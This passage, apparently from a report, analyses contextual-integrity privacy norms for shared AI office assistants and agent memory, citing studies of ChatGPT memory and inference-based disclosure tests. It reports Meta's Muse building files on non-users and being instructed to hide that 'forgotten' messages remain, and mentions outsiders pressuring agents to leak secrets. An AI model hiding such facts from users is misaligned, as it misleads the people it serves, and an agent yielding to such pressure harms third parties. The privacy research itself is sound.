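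Nissenbaum's writings give most support to the norms of origin. Her 2015 article ends by adding one word to the White House principle, so that companies must respect the *social* context in which people provide their data. In 2004 she had already required that information be gathered and spread in ways that suit its context and follow that context's norms of distribution. In 2019 she describes a priest who reveals a confession and a hypothetical census bureau that gives raw data to the immigration service. She calls both prima facie violations without asking what the recipients' norms would allow. Nissenbaum (2007) also points to the confidentiality rules of law and medicine, which bind the professional wherever the listener is. Legislators often think the same way, since many privacy policies, as Benthall notes, restrict information according to its original source.

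On this reading the football team learns nothing about the appointment, which seems right, but the reading works badly in an emergency. Suppose Sam tells the assistant in confidence that he is allergic to penicillin. He later collapses, and a paramedic asks whether he has any allergies. Under the norm of origin, the assistant should keep the confidence, which could kill him. A defender could plausibly reply that every confidence contains an unspoken exception for emergencies, but that exception exists because of what paramedics need to know, so it depends on the purposes of the destination.

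Following the destination's norms gives the right answer for the paramedic. It also fits some of Nissenbaum's examples, such as the tenant who shows a landlord proof of income and the mortgage applicant whose credit report goes to the bank. But in both, the subject supplies the information or signs a waiver, so they don't support passing facts on without the subject's knowledge. As a general rule, this reading is a reconstruction, and it fails wherever people in the recipient's context routinely ask for a lot of information. It would let the agent tell the team about Sam's appointment because players discuss their health. Nissenbaum and colleagues mention a partnership in which Fitbit, the maker of exercise trackers, would share activity data with a health insurer. Insurers ordinarily ask about health, so the destination's norms would allow this regardless of what people expected when they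 put on the tracker.

The assistant would not make these disclosures if the norms of both contexts had to permit them. The closest text is the 2004 theory, which, as Zimmer explains, requires a flow to satisfy two kinds of norm together. But both kinds belong to a single context, so applying the idea to two contexts is again a reconstruction. Under this reading, the assistant also wrongly refuses whenever it would under either of the other two, so the paramedic still gets no answer. Or suppose Sam breaks his ankle in a match and asks the team to spread the word. On Monday Maya, who is booking a room, asks the assistant why Sam wants one on the ground floor. The team's norms permit an answer, but the office's norm against discussing colleagues' health forbids it, so the assistant refuses to repeat something Sam wanted everyone to know.

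None of the three works as a complete rule, but together they suggest a sensible default. The agent can share a fact when the norms of both contexts permit it and should withhold it when neither does. When only one does, the agent should ask the person who told it the fact, and follow the norms of the original context until he answers. This default covers the football practice and the ankle. For the case where Sam is unconscious on the floor, someone must decide beforehand that a threat to life overrides a confidence, because an agent that works out exceptions for itself might also make one for a weaker reason, such as a captain being short of players.

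### At what moment a flow happens

To apply the test in time, an agent has to recognise a flow before it occurs. A flow runs from one party to another, so what counts as a flow in software depends largely on what counts as a party.

Sam's message to the assistant was a flow. Saving it passes the information to someone new only if other people can open the store, as in a channel whose members can all read its memory. Benthall and his co-authors argue that even in a closed store, holding data for a long time can threaten privacy although nothing moves, and they treat this as a gap in the theory. For the systems they surveyed that restrict reading, writing and deleting, they suggest a notion of information "stock" alongside flow.

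According to Liu, an item is exposed when it enters the prompt. By then the model has read it, and removing it from the reply can't undo that. Whether this also breaks an informational norm depends on whether the model is a separate party. If the store and the model together make up one assistant, pasting Sam's item into a prompt resembles a secretary opening a file. If an outside company runs the model, the test should count that company as a recipient. Benthall and his co-authors leave open whether technical mechanisms count as actors. Liu's position makes sense as a precaution in either case, because a model can't repeat an item it never received.

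If an agent sends six people a calendar invitation that includes Sam's reason, the disclosure must pass the test for each recipient. Even then, it may be too early to judge the disclosure, because some policies dictate what must happen afterward. Benthall's survey cites work by Anupam Datta and colleagues on such policies. For example, if Sam lets Priya see the reason on condition that she deletes it at the end of the month, nobody can know when she sees it whether she will meet the condition.

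### Using a fact without mentioning it

Suppose the assistant avoids 10 o'clock and proposes 11:30 without explanation. It has used what Sam told it, but Maya has read nothing about him. Whether anything has flowed to her depends on the definition of an information flow. In the later chapters of his dissertation, Benthall develops a definition that doesn't require anyone to state the fact. He treats an information flow as a chain of cause and effect, and adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a signal carries information because regularities in the world let someone draw inferences from it.

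Applied to Sam, this yields a check that a programmer could run. Let *h* be the hours, *r* the reason, and *y* = *f*(*h*, *r*) the reply that Maya sees, with everything else held fixed. If

*f*(*h*, *r*) = *f*(*h*, *r*′) for every other reason *r*′,

then the reason made no difference to the reply. An assistant that blocks out all absences alike passes. One that offers to move Sam's gym session but never his medical appointments fails, since an observant colleague could tell the two apart from what it offers. Language models vary their wording from run to run, so in practice the programmer would have to compare many replies for each reason.

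Passing doesn't prevent Maya from inferring something about the reason from the hours themselves. She can infer very little from a single blocked hour. But if the assistant avoids the same hour every Tuesday for three months, and everyone knows that the physiotherapist downstairs sees patients on Tuesdays, she may guess correctly. The assistant could hide the pattern by blocking the whole morning, but that would make Sam harder to meet.

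Silent use can also harm Sam without informing anyone. If the assistant leaves him off a demanding project because of his appointment, his manager sees only a list of names and may infer nothing from it. A theory of information flows can't easily explain what went wrong, but Nissenbaum's amended White House principle covers how companies *use* data as well as how they collect and disclose it. Sam told the assistant about his appointment so it could keep his calendar, and under that principle, judging his fitness for a project is a different purpose.

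Controlling what enters the prompt would prevent this only if it kept the appointment out. If Sam had mentioned the appointment with his manager present, Liu's rule would admit it when the manager asked for names, and Liu makes no claims about whether an agent's actions are safe. The substitution check can still catch the misuse. The programmer changes "medical appointment" to "client visit", keeps the hours the same and asks for the list again. If Sam now regularly appears on it, the assistant was using his health to decide.

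## The actors: who told the agent, whom the fact is about, and what role the agent plays

Contextual integrity requires a role for every party to an information flow. Sam writes to the office assistant as an employee, and Maya, as his colleague, asks it about him, but the assistant has no settled role. Nissenbaum takes roles from the context, and offices have not had AI assistants long enough to agree on one for them. Until they do, it is unclear whether typing a message to the assistant counts as Sam telling anybody anything.

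One could see the assistant as a channel, like a telephone, as its owner's delegate, or as something like a receptionist, who has a role of her own and serves many people. Writers on agents tend to adopt one of these views without comparing them, so the comparison below is this report's reconstruction.

### Channel, delegate or receptionist

If the assistant is a channel, Sam has told nobody until a person reads what he wrote, and he is then the sender of that flow. This is awkward because Sam may tell Maya about his own health whenever he likes, so a flow from him to her about his appointment has an acceptable sender, recipient, subject and information type. The only thing wrong is that the assistant delivered the information to her when he had not chosen to send it.

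The channel view requires that the assistant add nothing of its own and that nobody listen along the way, and both conditions are doubtful. Unlike a telephone, an assistant can pick out one remark from a conversation and repeat it three weeks later. The company that runs the model may also read what passes through it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major American AI companies refer users' conversations to the state on their own initiative, and divides these referrals into stages at which the recipient, the type of information and the terms change. Security engineers have another reason to reject the view. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, requires each agent to have its own identity instead of impersonating its user, and requires the system to check every action against both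 that identity and the authority the agent has inherited. A separate identity doesn't make the assistant a member of staff, but it fits badly with the idea that Sam is speaking directly to Maya. The channel view still suits plain relaying, as when Sam asks the assistant to let Maya know he is running late.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, calls a personal agent a "delegated proxy for its owner" and counts the owner among those entitled to every item. On this view, anyone who tells the agent something also tells the owner. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes the long-standing legal rules for human delegates, under which a delegate carries out instructions for a disclosed principal, binds that principal by doing so, and owes the principal loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) applies the idea to agents that deal with outsiders, who may flatter or pressure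 an agent, or invent an emergency, to extract information that the principal never agreed to release.

On this view, the verdict on Sam's message depends on who owns the agent. If he typed it to his own agent, he has told nobody else. If the agent is Maya's, he has already told her, even if he thought it was a scheduling tool, so passing the message to her discloses nothing new. The office assistant is a harder case because many people use it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports a proposal by Lior to identify the principal by level of involvement, supervisory power and direct control over what the agent does. That points to the employer, which would mean that Sam told his employer about a medical appointment when he meant to correct his calendar. Lior also allows for several principals at once, such as the developer and the company that deploys the agent.

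That outcome is fair to Sam only if he knew whose delegate he was writing to. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents acting for users on the web disclose their principals and purpose to the platforms they visit. A colleague writing to someone's agent needs the same information, and has more to lose than a platform does.

A receptionist also works for the employer, but people tell her things that they don't expect her to pass on to the manager. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) provides the closest formal model of such a role. Each user *i* is a separate principal with an authority level *p*ᵢ, private information *C*ᵢ, and a utility *U*ᵢ that combines success at the task, privacy and personal preferences. Someone outside the system sets a priority weight *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 for each user. The agent then chooses from a set of actions *F* that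 an explicit policy Π permits. The policy imposes two kinds of hard limit. When requests conflict, the agent may not serve a user with less authority at the expense of one with more, and it may reveal information in *C*ᵢ only to principals whom the policy authorises. Because these limits are separate, a manager can win every scheduling conflict with Sam without gaining access to Sam's reasons.

Trust in a human receptionist depends partly on a list of authorised people, and partly on everyone knowing roughly what receptionists repeat and that one who gossips may lose her job. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes to create a comparable expectation by holding conversational agents to a fiduciary duty, the obligation of a lawyer or an investment manager to act in a client's best interests. The proposal suits an agent with one client, but an office assistant has Sam and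 Maya as clients at the same time. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* mentions a human resources agent that mediates between two employees. Acting in the best interests of both clients may be impossible, so a shared assistant would need a duty of discretion towards everyone, with known exceptions.

The table applies the three views to the assistant that Sam's employer provides.

| View of the assistant | Sam types his message | His manager opens the assistant's memory | Priya wants the reason for an absence record |
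|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | He has told nobody | The manager is reading Sam's mail | She has to ask Sam, who didn't address the message to her |
| Delegate of the employer | He has told his employer | The employer is reading what Sam told it | She may have it, because she acts for the employer |
| Receptionist | He has told the assistant | The manager needs an office rule that allows it | She may have it if staff know that the assistant reports absences; otherwise it asks Sam |

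Under all three, Maya should get only the hours. They give different results for anyone who can claim to act for the employer, and Sam has most reason to worry about those people.

The delegate view describes a personal agent well. The receptionist view is better for a shared assistant, because staff can't use it freely if everything they tell it counts as told to management. But the employer has to establish that role by deciding what the assistant will repeat and to whom, and by telling the staff before they confide in it. If Sam's employer hasn't done this, he would be wise to assume that he is talking to management, since management can probably read what the assistant has stored.

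### Why an account does not identify a role

Priya is a human resources officer and also Sam's friend. Suppose Sam asks the assistant to tell her that he can't make lunch on Thursday because he is getting biopsy results. A week later, she asks it to list his absences this month, with reasons. Sam told Priya about the biopsy as a friend, and the human resources department doesn't know about it. Including the biopsy in the list would tell Priya nothing new, but it would put the information in a personnel file that other officers can read.

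The assistant can see that both messages involve Priya's account, but the account doesn't show whether she is asking as a friend or as an officer. Much of the software in this field discards the evidence of her role that does exist. Liu's system uses an identity resolver, which maps all of a person's email addresses, workspace accounts and phone numbers to a single participant. This stops the system from confusing two people, but if Priya writes to Sam's agent from her own phone as a friend and from her work account as an officer, the resolver merges the two roles. Liu says the design implements only the "recipient slice" of contextual integrity and leaves aside norms that apply within one audience. *Harness-MU* (2026), another design for shared agents, gives each user an "immutable" governance profile, with an authority level in a strictly ordered hierarchy. Priya's level stays the same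 whether she is recording an absence or planning a birthday lunch, and a ranking by authority can't represent her friendship with Sam.

An account may not identify the person using it. Chen and colleagues found reports of relatives, coworkers and strangers sharing one subscription and its conversation history. Voice assistants can mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user, and that speaker may then change the main user's request or hear private information.

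The place where a message will appear is often a better guide. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, includes an instruction that requires the agent to work out who will read each message and which norms apply to that reader. For example, a message to a manager should be professional and brief, and a message to a family group should leave out medical detail. This would help if Priya asked in the human resources channel, but not in a private chat, where she writes to the assistant in both roles. The same instruction forbids the agent from asking the user for clarification, so it would have to guess.

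Priya could declare her role instead. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal life, each naming the user and the permissions for that context. A service could then refuse to let the assistant fill in a personal form using work documents. This addresses a concern in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents with access to both someone's work and personal life will carry information between them. But Sam and Priya's friendship takes place largely at the office, so both of her requests would carry her work credential.

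For such cases the office could tie Priya's role to the task. The assistant would release reasons for absence only through the absence form, which human resources uses for nothing else and which records who opened it. Everywhere else it would treat Priya as a colleague. She loses little, because if she wants to know as a friend how the biopsy went, she can ask Sam.

### People who never spoke to the agent

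Users often write about other people, who become subjects without having sent anything. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect such people, calls this interdependent privacy. One of its real examples is a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages to help draft an article. Its test scenarios include group photographs, contact lists and AI-written meeting notes. Researchers have rarely studied these people. Of the 123 roles Chen and colleagues counted, only eight belonged to people involved solely because someone's data mentioned them. The count reflects what researchers chose to study, and such people are common in real mailboxes.

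Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the September 2026 announcement of its personal agent, describes Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. A guest who can't eat nuts tells her host this so that the host will feed her safely, and Muse, as the host's delegate, uses the fact for the same purpose. Nobody would mind if a human secretary did this. It would be inappropriate, though, for the invitation to tell all the guests why there would be no nuts.

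In October, journalists reported that Muse keeps far more than this. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analyses the agent's internal instructions, Muse updates files every hour on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The files cover how the user met each person, their shared interests, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, WIRED reported that Muse is instructed to keep a "page for every person in the user's life", based on prompts that the researcher Karan Joshi extracted.

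The evidence for the files is good, because users can open Muse's instructions and session logs themselves and a Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings. But the instructions don't show how complete or accurate the resulting pages are. Meta told TIME that it does not share the data with its advertising system or other users' agents, although "spying" in Wilkins's title suggests that someone else is reading the pages. Meta does collect lessons from many users' agents to improve the product, after the agents remove names and other identifying details.

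Meta's spokesperson also said that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". That description fits the nut allergy better than the mailbox. A user who connects an email account makes one choice to grant access, and the agent then reads thousands of messages that other people wrote only to the user.

A defender of Muse could argue that the agent is purely the user's delegate. The user has received these messages and knows these people, so a page about them in the user's own agent gives no information to anyone new. This argument is fair for facts that the user knows and remembers, but weaker for conclusions about who is allied with whom, which the agent may draw from years of messages and which no friend ever told the user. It also requires that Meta be unable to read the pages. Meta had promised to add encryption later in 2026 that would prevent it from reading them,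 but had not yet offered it when TIME published its article.

Nothing quite like these files existed before, so comparing them with established norms doesn't settle much, and the judgment has to rest on the three layers of evaluation. The user gains a more attentive assistant. The friend gains a safe dinner but bears the risk of a leak. Wilkins recounts a 404 Media report that, just before launch, Meta's engineers hurried to fix a flaw that would have let users into Muse's underlying database. It is unclear whether that database held the pages on friends. The purposes of friendship also count against the files, because people confide in friends partly on the understanding that nobody is keeping notes, and they may confide less if that understanding fails. This is a prediction, since nobody has measured whether people hold back from friends who use Muse, but it is a reason to treat a note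 about nuts differently from a running record of quarrels, even though both stay in the same place.

The friend has no way to object. Meta lets users decide what Muse can read and tell it to "forget" particular things, but its announcement offers the friend neither option. Even for the user, forgetting is partial, because TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat and that Muse has instructions not to mention this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found the same imbalance more widely. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but those people rarely received notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

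Suppose Sam tells his office's AI assistant that he is leaving early because his mother has had a fall, and Maya later asks why he left. The assistant can ask Sam what to share, but he has less standing to speak for his mother's health than for his own absence. It can't ask his mother, who has no account, so it should stay close to Sam's purpose in mentioning her. It can tell Maya that Sam has gone for the day. If Sam says to tell Maya about the fall, the assistant can do so, because sons ordinarily tell colleagues such things. If someone asks in March whether Sam could move to the Singapore office, the assistant shouldn't bring up his mother's frailty.

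### When the subject asks what others have said

Sometimes the person a fact is about also has an account with the assistant. Suppose Maya tells the assistant that Sam has missed two deadlines and that she is worried he is drinking. Sam then asks the assistant what people have said about him.

Contextual integrity doesn't give him a right to an answer just because the information is about him. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule under which a clinic may disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it. Although the patient is both the subject and the intended recipient, the disclosure still depends on someone else's approval.

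Sam still has a strong case. Maya may be wrong, and if the assistant uses her remark when it suggests people for a project, Sam is the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to correct it. But Maya was voicing a worry, not accusing him, and colleagues who expect the assistant to repeat their remarks will stop making them, including remarks that might have got him help. The assistant could tell Sam what was said without naming Maya, but in a small team he would guess it was her.

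The existing designs settle the question by accident, because their access rules don't depend on whom a fact is about. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, private information belongs to a user, and a policy determines which other principals may have it. The model doesn't represent the subject separately. In Liu's design, Sam could see Maya's remark about him only if he had been present when she made it or someone granted him access.

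The answer should depend on why Maya made the remark. If she is making a formal complaint, Sam has to learn its substance before anyone acts on it, because he can't respond to a complaint he hasn't heard. If she is asking how to raise the subject kindly, her conversation should stay private, and the assistant shouldn't use it in anything that affects Sam. Keeping the remark out of decisions about him matters more than whether he has access to it, since an unverified remark does him little harm unless it influences a decision.

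### When a fact has two subjects

Sam and his wife Elena, who works in accounts, are separating. Sam tells the assistant so that it will stop booking them on the same business trips. Elena has told nobody at work. Maya, who arranges travel, asks why Sam and Elena no longer fly together.

Nissenbaum mentions the anger people feel when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage. Her example has one injured spouse, but the other may have given the friend permission. The theory has one parameter for the subject and no rule for whose wishes count when the information is about two people. The same problem arises in email and chat, since each message thread between Sam and Elena has two senders and is about both of them.

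If either spouse could release the fact, the spouse more willing to share it would decide for both, and Elena might learn from Maya that the whole office knew. If both had to agree, Elena could stop Sam from having the assistant tell Priya that he needs a new emergency contact. Sam could control details such as his new address, and Elena the name of her lawyer, but they can't divide control of the separation itself, because telling someone that Sam is separating from his wife also reveals that Elena is separating from her husband.

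People manage this fairly well without a rule. Each spouse tells the people whose help they need, and both wait to tell everyone else until they are both ready. An assistant could do the same. At Sam's request, it would tell Priya what she needs to update his records, and at Elena's request, it would tell Priya what she needs to update Elena's. It would tell Maya only to book them separately, and it would tell the rest of the office nothing until both Sam and Elena had agreed.

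Asking Elena for permission to mention the separation would reveal that Sam had already discussed it at work, so the assistant should first ask Sam whether he wants it to raise the matter with her. If Elena denied that they were separating, an item that reads "Sam and Elena are separating" would be false or premature. "Sam says that he and Elena are separating" would still be accurate, and the assistant could tell from it that it had heard only from Sam.

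## What kind of information a memory holds after it is summarised or inferred

The assistant can record Sam's one message about Tuesday as "unavailable from 10 to 11", "medical appointment" or "probably ill". Contextual integrity treats these as three different types of information, and an office has different norms for each. A memory's type is hard to establish because the software that condenses and combines conversations can change it without anyone choosing to.

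### One message at several levels of detail

| What the assistant stores | How it relates to Sam's message | Who at work would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable Tuesday 10–11 | Leaves out the reason | Any colleague |
| Medical appointment Tuesday 10–11 | Repeats it | Sam, and Priya when she records an absence |
| Often has medical appointments | Generalises from a single case | Nobody |
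| Probably ill | Adds a conclusion | Nobody |

Leaving out the reason is safe, because the hours follow from what Sam wrote and reveal less. The last two entries go beyond his message and may be false, since he could be having a routine check-up. Sam also can't correct a conclusion he doesn't know the assistant has drawn.

The assistant does better to store the hours of Sam's appointment and the reason for it as two linked items with different permitted readers. If it stored only "medical appointment Tuesday 10–11", it would have to remove the reason every time a colleague asked about Sam's hours, and forgetting once would expose it. With only the hours, though, it couldn't help Priya. Storing two items works for things Sam said, but it doesn't settle which norms apply to a conclusion he never stated.

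### The data food chain

Nissenbaum compares personal data to a food chain, in which analysts derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones. She borrows an early example from Ruth Gavison, in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest warmly and mentions being his first confessor. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify this guest as the murderer, which they could not do from either remark alone.

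More recently, the department store Target analysed its customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Customers knew that the shop had a record of what they bought, but the inference shocked people. Companies generally assume that the norms for data also cover what they infer from it, so if they may hold a record of purchases, they may also hold the inferences. Nissenbaum thinks that common sense, if anything, would do the reverse and apply the norms for information about pregnancy to purchases of the vitamins and toiletries that reveal it.

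She doesn't adopt either direction as a rule, because an inferred fact needs its own evaluation, whatever statistics produced it. Suppose a medical insurer takes over a fitness-tracking company and predicts customers' heart disease from their weight and exercise. People expect information about heart disease to flow under medical confidentiality, and in her view that expectation still applies when the insurer can calculate the information. She compares this to fertiliser bombs, which nobody would defend making on the ground that each ingredient is harmless. The American government responded to such bombs by proposing that buyers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser should register, so judgments about a product can justify new limits on an ingredient. American authorities likewise restricted the flow of social security numbers after the numbers' role in identity fraud became clear.

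Suppose Sam asks an AI office assistant in the team channel to keep the first Tuesday of every month free, then to give him directions to the city hospital, and later to find him a desk away from anyone with a cold. Any colleague may know about each request. If the assistant concludes that Sam is probably having chemotherapy, the fact that he made all three requests openly doesn't entitle it to tell the office. But it shouldn't treat the requests themselves as medical secrets, because then it couldn't keep his Tuesdays free or find him a desk. The simplest precaution is for the assistant not to draw or store conclusions that its task doesn't require.

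Some inferred facts have no established norms. Data brokers sort consumers into categories they invent, such as "rural everlasting" for older, poorer and less educated people in the countryside. Nissenbaum does not sharply distinguish these labels from familiar ones like heart disease, since both are used to single people out for different treatment. If an assistant labelled Sam "low availability", the office would have no custom about who may see the label.

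The theory has more trouble at the bottom of the chain, with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse or the reading of a motion sensor. These records mean nothing until someone interprets them. A pulse might turn out to be a click that submitted a search for syphilis on a medical website. Informational norms concern things that people understand, so nobody has a norm for a pulse, and Nissenbaum admits that the theory seems to be "at a loss" over whether such flows respect privacy. A maker of smart building controls told her that privacy didn't apply to its product, which recorded only temperature, light and movement, though those readings can reveal who is in which room.

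She argues that rival theories only postpone the difficulty, because someone who defines privacy as secrecy or control still has to explain why a particular signal deserves protection, and can do so only by saying what the signal reveals.

Agents mostly save meaningful sentences, but they also keep message times and the embeddings used for search. A log showing that Sam wrote to the assistant at three in the morning for two weeks falls under no obvious norm until someone concludes that he isn't sleeping. In a footnote, Nissenbaum describes a project with Benthall, Datta and Tschantz to add "origin" to the theory, for cases where the information type no longer restricts flows reliably. An agent can easily record a memory's origin when it creates the memory, but may be unable to reconstruct that origin later.

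### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of ChatGPT's memory came from users' words and how much from inference. The researchers recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under European law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them. ChatGPT saves memories by calling a tool named "bio", so the researchers could trace each entry to the message that triggered it. They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and used GPT-4o to classify the entries' contents.

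| Finding | Share of the 2,050 entries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved the entry without a detectable request | 96% |
| The entry holds personal data, as European law defines it | 28% |
| The entry holds data in the law's special categories, such as health or religion | 7% |
| The entry holds psychological information | 52% |

According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT can save useful details without being asked, but OpenAI trained it not to remember sensitive information unless a user requests it. Even so, 35% of participants had something about their health in memory.

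Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, and 14% recorded an emotion, so the 52% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The legal categories are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100 entries.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful, because 84% are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. That figure measures word overlap with earlier memories as well as with the user's own messages. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each entry followed from the user's history are a better guide. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that it had no access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved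 "User likes Nirvana." A mistake about that does no harm, but the same kind of inference can turn a question about visiting hours on a cancer ward into an entry saying that the user has cancer.

As a remedy, the researchers trained models to reword questions before a user sends them. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for strategies to quit cannabis, which leaves less to attribute to the person asking. In a small test on 36 questions, rewording nearly always reduced what was attributed to the user and usually kept the answer useful. Rewording wouldn't help Sam with his calendar, because the assistant needs to know that the appointment is his.

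Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the audit with 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Users had explicitly requested fewer than 5% of the entries, which confirms the earlier result in very different countries. The paper also reports health information in 41% of entries, but this is a generous count. In 62% of those cases the information was a detail such as age, gender or occupation, and the classifying model gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score.

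Their examples show another way for a memory to change type. People asked about temporary symptoms, and ChatGPT saved these as lasting conditions, as in "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". Zaman and Hoque altered the details of these examples to protect the users and didn't measure how often this happened. The change matters for the norms because a cough that explains Sam's absence in March might affect whether someone offers Sam a job if it is recorded as chronic. If each entry had a date, the assistant could at least tell that the information about the cough was old.

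Both audits cover ChatGPT's older memory. OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations. Combining conversations gives the system more opportunities to infer things, so the share of inferred entries may now be higher.

### Secrets that no single conversation contains

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., October 2026) introduced MemJoin, a test of whether agents reveal facts they can infer only by combining several conversations. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, on another day, mentions the code used to book it. Later the user finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three records show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. When asked for a packing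 list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't depend on it. Checking each message as it arrives wouldn't prevent this, because a date or a code is harmless until the other records exist.

The researchers wrote 288 fictional histories, starting each from a secret that linked a person to a sensitive service, a site and a date. Three language models checked every history. To pass, a history had to reveal the link to at least two of the models when read whole, but to none of them in any single session or in a version with one cross-reference broken. Six memory systems then read the sessions in order, and each selected what to store. For a later task that didn't require the secret, each system retrieved at most five items, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answer under an instruction not to volunteer unneeded private facts. The researchers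 ran each case three times and counted the secret as disclosed if at least two answers gave the service, site and date and tied them to the right person.

The model disclosed between 5.9% and 13.9% of the secrets when given retrieved memories, depending on the memory system, and between 6.6% and 17.7% when given everything the system had stored. It disclosed 22.9% when given the original conversations and none when given no history.

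The lower disclosure rates with memory don't show that the systems were discreet. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, retained all three parts of the secret in only 60% of trials. *MemArena* (2026), another test of memory assistants, includes 5,475 requests from people who shouldn't have received the owner's secret. The assistants didn't reveal it in 4,202 of these, mostly because they had not retained it or gave an irrelevant answer. Memory can also make a secret easier to reveal. With the system A-Mem, the model disclosed 40 secrets, 15 of which it had not disclosed when it read the full conversations.

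One MemJoin experiment shows how much disclosure depends on the links between records. The researchers replaced the names and identifiers that records shared with labels unique to each clause, so that the model couldn't easily tell that two records concerned the same person. In the 207 cases compared, where the service, site and date were still visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. In Nissenbaum's terms, the change removed the subject, the person the information is about. A clinic's October counselling programme is no secret, but linking it to Sam makes it information about Sam's health.

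The researchers also tried five remedies. These are the results for A-Mem.

| Remedy | Secrets disclosed, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Masking personal details in the records | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Removing shared names and identifiers | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
| Retrieving one record instead of five | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% |
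| A second model that filters the answer | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

The filter looks best, but it was given a description of what each task permitted. An office assistant would have to work that out for itself. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks whose criteria included leaving out unrelated personal information. The privacy instruction worked better with MemGPT, roughly halving disclosure, but the model also refused more often.

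These rates may not apply to the strongest current agents. The histories were synthetic, other language models graded the answers, and the models tested were all open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. A stronger model might be better at keeping secrets, but it would also be better at inferring them. When Yang and colleagues let one of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B, reason before answering, it tended to complete more tasks and disclose more secrets.

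### Who may receive a combined memory

If the assistant can't recognise a dangerous combination in advance, it can still limit who receives combined memories. Liu gives each memory item an audience made up of the agent's owner and the people present when the item was recorded. Liu then sets out four ways to treat an item that the agent derives from other items.

Suppose the agent belongs to Sam. He tells Maya and Priya, with the agent present, that he will be away on Tuesday mornings in March. In another conversation he tells Priya and Tom, a colleague who gives him lifts, that he is having physiotherapy that month. The agent could merge the two into "Sam has physiotherapy on Tuesday mornings in March", which neither conversation actually stated. Liu's rule gives the merged item the intersection of its sources' audiences, the people who belong to both:

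{Sam, Maya, Priya} ∩ {Sam, Priya, Tom} = {Sam, Priya}.

| Treatment | When Liu uses it | Result for Sam's two remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep separate | The sources can stay apart | Maya and Priya may receive the absences, and Priya and Tom the physiotherapy |
| Intersect | The agent needs one indivisible item | Only Priya, besides Sam, may receive the merged item |
| Grant | Someone with authority explicitly widens access to this item | Tom may also receive it, if Sam allows that |
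| Suppress | The agent can't identify every source, or can reach one only through a grant | The agent doesn't create the item, or never uses it |

If the agent combined the audiences instead, Maya would learn about the physiotherapy and Tom would learn when it was. With an intersection, Priya learns only what she could have worked out from the two conversations. The agent can still give Maya the original remark about the absences, so she can plan around them.

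A grant covers one exact group. If Sam allows the merged item to go to Tom, the agent may use it when talking to Tom or to Priya, but not in a chat with both, because neither the original audience nor the granted one includes the two of them. Grants also don't carry over to new items. If the agent later merged the physiotherapy with something else, it would ignore Sam's permission for Tom, since otherwise the permission could survive in the new item after Sam had withdrawn it. But if Sam deletes either remark, the agent must stop using anything it derived from that remark, although Liu hasn't tested this part of the design.

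Suppression is the crudest treatment. In eight constructed cases, intersection always kept derived items available and suppression never did, which is roughly what the definitions imply. Even when an item is available, the agent may not give a useful answer. When Liu added the rules to an existing agent, the agent wrongly declined to answer in all five runs of one intersection scenario.

Summaries that mix audiences are the hardest to handle. When a summary no longer shows which conversations it came from, the software has no list of audiences to intersect. It also can't cut out the parts that Maya shouldn't see, unless a model guesses where each part came from. In an earlier version of the system, Liu therefore withheld these summaries from everyone but the owner, including any harmless facts in them. Better records would solve only part of the problem. Adding sources can shrink the intersection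 but never widen it, so a profile built from fifty conversations might end up with Sam as its sole reader. It makes more sense to write a separate profile for each audience.

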